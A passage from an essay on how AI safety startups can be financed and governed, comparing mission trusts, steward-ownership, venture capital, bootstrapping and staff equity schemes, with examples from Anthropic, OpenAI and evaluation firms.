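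Fried argues that a trust that investors can dismiss will push the company towards its mission, but not so far that it provokes them. This is sensible when the disagreement is over tactics, but less reassuring when safety would cost investors a lot of money. The trust exists for that situation, which is also when investors would have the strongest reason to dismiss it.

Gioino reports that only three companies have ever given mission guardians power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. This count seems too low, since the Novo Nordisk Foundation can outvote every other shareholder and the company has lasted for decades. But that foundation owns more than a quarter of the shares, so it would share the losses from a costly decision. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, which makes them more independent but may also make investors less willing to trust them.

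### Whether suppliers of money and computing power keep control

Weiss's main objection to all these structures is that votes are only part of control. A company also depends on whoever provides its money, computing power and expertise. Even directors who care only about the public may give in to these providers if the company would otherwise fail.

OpenAI provides the best evidence that formal control can quickly become useless when staff and a supplier have alternatives. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit, who had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor and the supplier of its computing power. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about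 safety, had led to the dismissal, so the case offers little evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model.

Anthropic's suppliers get no votes from their Class N shares, even though Amazon and Google together hold 28% of the company. Any influence they have comes from contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract in which the chip company Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for equipment rent. Notes issued while certain breaches continue carry 13% interest instead of 9%. Google can make some of its promised funding depend on revenue targets.

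A revenue target could affect a safety decision without anyone making a threat. If the directors delayed a model for more testing and Anthropic missed its target, it might lose access to money it had planned to spend on computing. Anthropic has withheld the targets from the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how likely this is.

Zinner replies that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing has also strengthened Anthropic's position. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and the $117 billion it raised would cover spending at that rate for more than a year and a half. Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, and those that own its shares would lose money by damaging it.

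This is a good answer for the next year or two but a weaker one over the longer term, because Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in total commitments and will need continued growth or more outside money to meet them. No trust can remove that pressure, but the trust can appoint directors who are willing to say no, so that a supplier has to carry out a threat instead of merely hinting at it.

Weiss also warns that outside guardians may lack the knowledge to use their power well. An engineer who helped build a model will usually know more about its faults than a trustee who reads a summary. A trust can hire its own experts or consult independent evaluators, which could create work for AI safety companies. But it has to learn that a problem exists before it can ask about it.

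### Why no AI safety company is known to have done it

No AI safety company is publicly known to be fully steward-owned or owned by a Danish-style foundation. Apollo Research's mission directors and Luthien's planned Mission Guardian give people with a safety mandate a role in governance, but neither company has announced a rule that would stop its owners from selling control.

Mozilla.ai comes closer on ownership. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation launched the company in 2023 with a $30 million commitment. It builds open-source tools for developers of AI applications, including guardrail software, but most of its work aims to make AI easier to build with and keep it open, so it is a borderline AI safety company at best. Its nonprofit origin protects it from venture investors who need an exit, but it has no known rule preventing the foundation from selling it.

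Purpose Foundation's 2023 slides listed OpenAI as a suitable case for steward-ownership, alongside Ecosia and the messaging service Signal. OpenAI's nonprofit still has control, but investors now own shares with no cap on returns. Evidently, a company that needs enough money can abandon steward-ownership's principle on profits while keeping its principle on control.

Examples are probably lacking because most AI safety companies are only a few years old and the investors who know the field best usually offer standard shares. A company also needs steady profits before it can buy shares back, and a startup still doing research doesn't have them.

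A profitable testing company is a much better candidate, partly because steward-ownership would stop an AI developer from buying the firm that evaluates its models. Customers and regulators might then trust the firm's reports more. The example company could commit to this from its first day by putting its voting rights in a trust. But a developer that provided half the company's revenue could influence what the company published without owning it.

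## Speed, hiring and competition against venture-backed rivals

A company without venture capital may have to compete with rivals that have it. Those rivals can build products sooner, offer staff shares that might become very valuable, and lose money for years while they win customers. However, venture capital's effect on growth is easy to overstate, because investors choose companies that were likely to grow quickly anyway.

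### How much growth venture money causes

Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, linked US census records, which cover almost every American business with employees, to several databases of venture deals. About 0.2% of companies had venture backing between 1980 and 2019, yet they produced 10.6% of the net growth in jobs from 1990 onwards. Ando counts a company as high-growth if its workforce grows by more than 20% a year on average for five years and passes 100 people within 20 years. About 22% of the venture-backed companies founded between 1980 and 2010 met that definition, compared with less than 1% of all companies.

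These figures don't measure how the same company would do with and without venture capital. Researchers estimate that by comparing venture-backed companies with others that looked similar at the start.

*On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) used 25 years of data to compare venture-backed companies with similar companies that had no venture capital. The venture-backed companies grew larger, whether they eventually succeeded or failed, but were no more profitable at exit. They were also less likely to fail, mainly because few failed in the first years after the investment, which is roughly what one would expect of companies with a lot of investors' money. These results give a founder who wants a lasting, profitable business little reason to give up control, though a founder who wants to reach as many customers as possible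 may care more about size.

Other matched comparisons show a bigger gap. *Passive Versus Active Growth* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) matched companies on their founders' early choices and found that those with venture capital were about five times as likely to grow as those without. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, by the same economists, covers almost all registered US businesses and puts an upper bound of 600% on the returns to venture capital.

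The estimate is an upper bound because investors meet the founders, read the plans and call the customers, so they know things that the researchers don't. If they pick the better of two companies that look identical on paper, the difference between the companies is wrongly counted as an effect of their money. Both papers also measure growth by equity events, such as a stock-market listing or an acquisition. Venture investors push for these events, while a founder who refuses to sell may build a large company that is never counted as a success.

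Even by this measure, most listings and acquisitions happen without venture capital. Catalini and colleagues found that nearly half of the companies whose equity growth passed $10 million had neither taken venture money nor made the early choices that usually go with ambitious growth. Above $100 million, 78% had done one or both. The example company's $25 million sale would fall in the range where companies often do neither.

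Ando uses a mathematical model to separate the effect of investors' advice from the effect of their money. In the model, a new company chooses between venture capital, angel investors and bank loans. Venture capitalists give advice that makes innovation more likely to succeed, and in return they take an extra 3.3% of the equity compared with angels in similar deals. At age ten, a venture-backed company in the model has 22% more staff than it would have had with angel money. With bank loans, it would have had 52% fewer staff than with angel money.

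The 22% depends on the assumption that the extra shares founders give up for advice are worth roughly as much as the advice. If founders give them up partly because a famous investor impresses customers, or because nobody else will invest as much, the model includes those benefits in the value of the advice. An AI safety company might also benefit less from the advice than most companies, since few investors know how to sell a test for scheming in AI models.

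The loss from borrowing is the more important number for a founder who has already ruled out venture capital. Companies with great potential spend heavily on research that may not work, so financing it with debt carries a high risk of default. On this evidence, a research-heavy safety company would do better to find a patient shareholder than a lender. A revenue-based advance probably falls between the two, because the payments shrink when sales do. The estimates apply only to the companies with the most potential, so a steady testing business that grows at 30% a year would presumably lose much less by borrowing.

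### When being early matters

Venture-backed companies get to market sooner. In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) used hand-collected data on Silicon Valley technology startups and found that venture capital was associated with a significantly shorter time to a first product, especially for innovators as opposed to imitators. Innovators were also more likely to get venture capital, so some of them may have been quicker even without it. But the money itself must help, because it lets companies hire engineers long before customers could pay for them. According to Ando, venture-backed companies typically raise more than ten times their revenue in their first year, compared with 3.4 times for angel-backed companies.

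How much the delay matters depends on what the company sells. The first audits under Illinois's law are due in 2028. If the example company's first year were 2027, its profits wouldn't add up to $1 million until August 2029, and it would then still have to build the software. It could do audits by hand in the meantime, but a rival that started with $1 million might already have signed the developers it wanted.

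In their essay for BlueDot, Landes and Mawby argue that a safety product that arrives six months sooner could decide whether widely used AI systems are protected. This is convincing for a tool that monitors coding agents, because customers already use those agents. But two of the essay's examples suggest that arriving early matters less to the company than to the public. Stripe began in 2010, more than a decade after online payments, and Slack arrived in 2013, when people had been sending messages over networks since the 1980s. Landes and Mawby use these companies to show that good opportunities can stay open for years, but a bootstrapped founder could also cite them as a reason not to hurry.

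A safety company that reaches the market late may therefore still find customers, but it can't undo harm that happened while it was saving up. A founder who expects very dangerous AI systems within three years has a much better reason to take an investor's money than one who expects them in fifteen.

### What staff shares are worth without a sale

A bootstrapped company can pay decent salaries. AE Studio advertises $180,000 to $240,000 for alignment researchers, though grants probably help it pay that much. A frontier developer can usually offer more, along with valuable shares. Suppose it offers an engineer $400,000 and the example company offers $200,000. Closing even a quarter of that gap for one engineer would cost $50,000, a sixth of the example company's year 1 profit.

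Venture-backed startups often can't match such salaries either. Weiss explains that they pay less than the market rate and make up for it with shares, whose value has no upper limit. An engineer who accepts this is betting on an exit. Weiss cites data for 2011 to 2023 in which the average time from a company's first venture investment to its exit was five to six years for acquisitions and five to eight for listings.

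The investors also get paid first if the company is sold. They usually hold preferred shares, which let them take either their money back or their percentage of the sale price. Staff hold ordinary shares and divide what is left.

Suppose the engineer can choose between 1% of the example company and 0.25% of a rival that has sold a fifth of its shares for $20 million. The table leaves out tax, later share issues and anything the engineer pays for the shares.

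| Sale price of the company | 1% of the example company | 0.25% of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | Dividends, if any | Dividends, if any |
| $15 million | $150,000 | Nothing |
| $25 million | $250,000 | About $16,000 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
| $1 billion | Out of reach | $2.5 million |

The example company's shares are the better offer at any price it could plausibly sell for. The rival's shares are worth more only if the rival becomes enormous, which a confident engineer may well believe it will. Many people who accept startup shares don't consider that investors are paid before them, so a small company can point this out to recruits.

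This works only if the founders are willing to sell. If they promise never to, the engineer's 1% earns only a share of profits, which total about $7 million over eight years. Even if the company reinvests nothing, that share is at most $72,000 before tax, under a third of what the stake would bring in a $25 million sale. The dividends can continue after year 8, but that may not appeal much to a recruit with a mortgage.

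### Profit shares and company buybacks

A company that doesn't plan an exit can give staff a share of its profits instead. If the example company has eight staff in year 1 and sets aside 20% of its operating profit for them, each receives $7,500. By year 8 the pool has grown from $60,000 to about $376,000. But if the company has hired in step with its revenue, it has about 50 staff, so each still receives $7,500 and the first eight get nothing extra for having built the company.

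Founders can fix this by promising each early employee a percentage of profit. An engineer with 1% would get $3,000 in year 1 and nearly $19,000 in year 8, with no need for votes, a valuation or a buyer. The contract has to specify whether payments continue after the engineer leaves. Ending them gives the engineer a reason to stay, while continuing them may mean paying a good part of the company's profit to people who no longer work there.

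Buybacks work more like ordinary startup shares. The company promises to buy shares from its staff at a price set by a formula, for example by valuing the business at twice its annual revenue. An engineer who owned 1% and left at the end of year 5 would receive about $114,000, or 13% of that year's profit.

The company can afford one such payment but not many at once. If staff together owned 15%, their shares would be worth about $3.8 million at the end of year 8, or two years' profit. A company that limited buybacks to 20% of its annual profit would need ten years to buy all those shares, assuming it had stopped growing. Staff who sense trouble will want to sell at the same time, and a formula based on last year's revenue would overpay those who sell first at the expense of those who stay.

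Some supporters of safety startups have proposed a trust through which founders and staff at many companies would own small stakes in each other's businesses. Staff at a company that never sells could then gain from the sale of another, but they would still depend on exits.

Some recruits may care less about any of this. The resignations from frontier labs in the autumn of 2026 may have increased the number of experienced people looking for safety work, and Anthropic's listing should let some of its former staff live comfortably on a lower salary. It is unclear how many of those who left have joined small safety companies rather than nonprofits, universities or other labs. One or two such hires would make a big difference to a company of eight. But a recruit who still owns shares in a developer shouldn't test that developer's models, and may have to sell the shares first.

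### Competing with better-funded companies

Irregular's $80 million would pay one researcher at the top of AE Studio's salary range for more than 330 years, while the example company's year 1 profit would cover 15 months. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, in the round Menlo Ventures led, and another $150 million in February 2026. A small company can't catch up with either company by working harder, so it has to choose products for which money isn't decisive.

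Larger security firms are also entering the market by buying startups that sell tools for protecting AI systems. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Such a buyer can add AI testing to a bank's existing network security contract, perhaps at no extra charge. The example company cannot compete with that on price. If it cut its prices by a fifth and kept the same customers, its $300,000 profit would become a $100,000 loss.

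The better-funded company probably wins when customers compare products mainly on price and features, or when reaching them takes a large sales team. Guardrail software for banks is an example. Capital also matters for interpretability research on very large models because of the computing power it requires, unless a model developer lends that computing power.

A large staff matters less when the product is a judgement that other people have to believe. A regulator reading a report on a frontier model wants to know whether the tester was competent and free to publish, and a tester with 300 engineers has no great advantage on either count. A tester owned by a big technology supplier may be at a disadvantage if its parent also sells other products to the model's developer.

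Evaluators with outside investors can be trustworthy too. Irregular and Apollo Research both test frontier models and have investors, and a company with reserves can better afford to lose a customer over a harsh report.

Landes and Mawby compare an AI agent's actions to card payments. A card payment passes through a terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank, and each can check for fraud. An agent's action similarly passes through several services before it has any effect, and a safety check can be placed at each one. The analogy is encouraging for small firms, although Landes and Mawby don't use it that way, because a small company could specialise in one of these checks and leave the rest to others.

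The danger for a small supplier of a single check is that a company already handling the traffic adds the check itself. BlueDot's essay gives the example of Cloudflare, which began by delivering web pages faster and now makes security decisions that affect much of the internet. It could add security features cheaply because the traffic already passed through its machines. A small supplier would be safest where the check requires unusual expertise, or where customers don't want the company that runs a service to inspect it.

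### Whether AI coding tools narrow the gap

AI coding tools could greatly reduce the cost of the example company's product. The table shows when its pre-tax profits would have covered the cost if customers paid on completion.

| Cost of the product | Profits cover it by | Rival's head start |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Month 8 of year 3 | About 31 months |
| $500,000 | Month 7 of year 2 | About 18 months |
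| $250,000 | Month 10 of year 1 | 10 months |

Cheaper software development helps a bootstrapped company more than a venture-backed rival, at least with its first product, because the rival has the same tools but wasn't held back by a lack of money. Tringas saw this effect as an investor and gave it as one reason founders needed less money from Calm Company Fund.

The venture-backed rival can spend what it saves on other things, however. If it has $1 million and a product costs $250,000 to build, it can build four products, or build one and spend $750,000 on selling it. If customers want a complete set of tools from one supplier, the small company may be no better off than before.

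Cheap tools don't reduce every cost. A testing company still has to pay for computing when it runs a test thousands of times on a large model, and someone still has to decide which dangers are worth testing for. Customers can use the tools too. A bank that can generate its own routine tests in a week has less reason to buy them, so a testing company will have to earn more of its revenue from things the bank can't produce itself, such as knowledge of how models fail and a report that outsiders accept. A small company can afford most of this work, but often can't afford the computing.

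### The case for venture money

A large part of BlueDot's case for startups compares them with nonprofits, and much of that comparison also applies to companies without venture investors. Landes and Mawby argue that founders learn from sales whether anyone wants their work, whereas a research group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers of a theory. They add that a company can give its staff shares, and that its failure is visible to everyone, while the failure of unused research goes unnoticed. A bootstrapped company has all of these advantages, and it learns whether customers want its work sooner than a startup that can spend four years of investors' cash pursuing a theory.

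Venture capital gives a company a large amount of money quickly, the freedom to try several ideas with it, and introductions to customers. Landes and Mawby mention Flapping Airplanes, an AI research startup that raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. Flapping Airplanes isn't a safety company, so its round shows what investors will pay for AI research in general. Among safety companies, Goodfire's $150 million round comes close, but White Circle's $11 million may be a more realistic guide for a young safety company.

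Most of the essay's historical examples are large companies that used their position to spread a safety measure. Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, which lost it some market share but may have saved a million lives. WhatsApp gave billions of people encrypted messages by building existing technology into its app. Apple put fingerprint data on a separate chip and accepted the resulting conflicts with the US government.

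These are good arguments for being big but weaker ones for venture capital, because each company was well established when it acted, and its owners either agreed or couldn't stop it. A venture fund in its ninth year, with investors waiting for their money, would have strong reason to object if one of its startups wanted to give away its main invention.

Other supporters of safety startups concede that most will fail, but argue that the few that succeed could do an enormous amount of good. They add that spending on AI safety is so small compared with spending on making AI more capable (1 to 250 by one rough estimate) that caution is hard to justify. Critics reply that this reasoning suits an investor with dozens of companies better than a founder with only one.

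Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different people's interests. If 40 companies like the example each took the gamble with a 30% chance of a $100 million sale, on average 12 would succeed and 28 would disappear. The founders of those 28 may regret it, but the public could still be better off if 12 large companies do more for safety than 40 small ones. That is plausible for monitoring software, which gets better as more customers send in examples of misuse. It is less plausible for evaluation, because several independent testers are likely to find faults that one big tester misses, and losing 28 of them would leave developers answerable to fewer people.

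Another difficulty is that, if powerful AI arrives within a few years, the quickest exit for many safety startups will be a sale to a frontier developer that wants their staff and methods. A company hoping for such a sale has a reason to keep its best research secret, whereas most people working on safety would want it published. Many software companies publish their code and still make money, as supporters point out, but a developer would probably pay less for a method that its competitors can already use. An evaluator also can't remain independent once a developer owns it.

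A more basic objection is that better safety products may speed up the race to build powerful AI, because they prevent embarrassing failures, which are one of the few things that slow developers down. Defenders of safety startups reply that the race would probably continue anyway, because money, appeals to national security and a vague preference for building things drive it. The objection applies to any successful safety company, however it is financed, but a founder who takes it seriously might be glad to grow slowly.

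### What an unusual structure costs

A founder could take venture money under a structure meant to protect the mission. Weiss argues that this is expensive for most startups, whether or not the protection works.

Investors who normally have a say in when a company is sold will want compensation, probably a lower price per share, if an outside guardian makes that decision. If the example company's investor wanted 15% for $1 million instead of 10%, the guardian's veto would cost the other shareholders $1.25 million in a $25 million sale. Weiss adds that founders may be less willing to devote years to a company if outsiders can dismiss them over a debatable point about safety.

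Unfamiliar paperwork also deters investors. Weiss cites a study in which 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed a model published by the National Venture Capital Association, a US trade body. A public benefit corporation can use that model with few changes, but a limited liability company, the form OpenAI chose for its capped-profit business, can't. A limited liability company can also create tax problems for a fund's own investors, such as pension funds and endowments.

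Famous founders can ignore much of this. Anthropic's early funding rounds were 10 to 20 times the usual size, and investors that eager will accept a trust they don't fully understand. An ordinary startup lacks that power and might be tempted to adopt a safeguard that changes little. Weiss notes that this would preserve much of the good publicity at a fraction of the cost. Customers should therefore be most sceptical of protections that investors readily accepted.

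Weiss infers these disadvantages from how startup finance normally works, and their size is uncertain. The data on public benefit corporations, the mildest of the structures, show no sign that they deter investors, though stronger structures very likely do. Most of the disadvantages come from asking venture investors to accept terms they dislike, so a company that never planned to raise venture capital can avoid those. The example company could put its votes in a trust and borrow against its revenue from a lender who would care mainly about next month's sales. Its remaining problem would be hiring, because recruits would have to accept profit shares or buybacks instead of a chance at a fortune.

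Weiss also counts slower innovation as a loss to society, whatever kind of AI the company develops. That is debatable for a company building frontier models, since many people who worry about AI would welcome a delay. It is much harder to dispute for a safety company, because if a trust or a cap on returns makes an evaluator raise less money and hire fewer testers, some models will reach the public with less testing.
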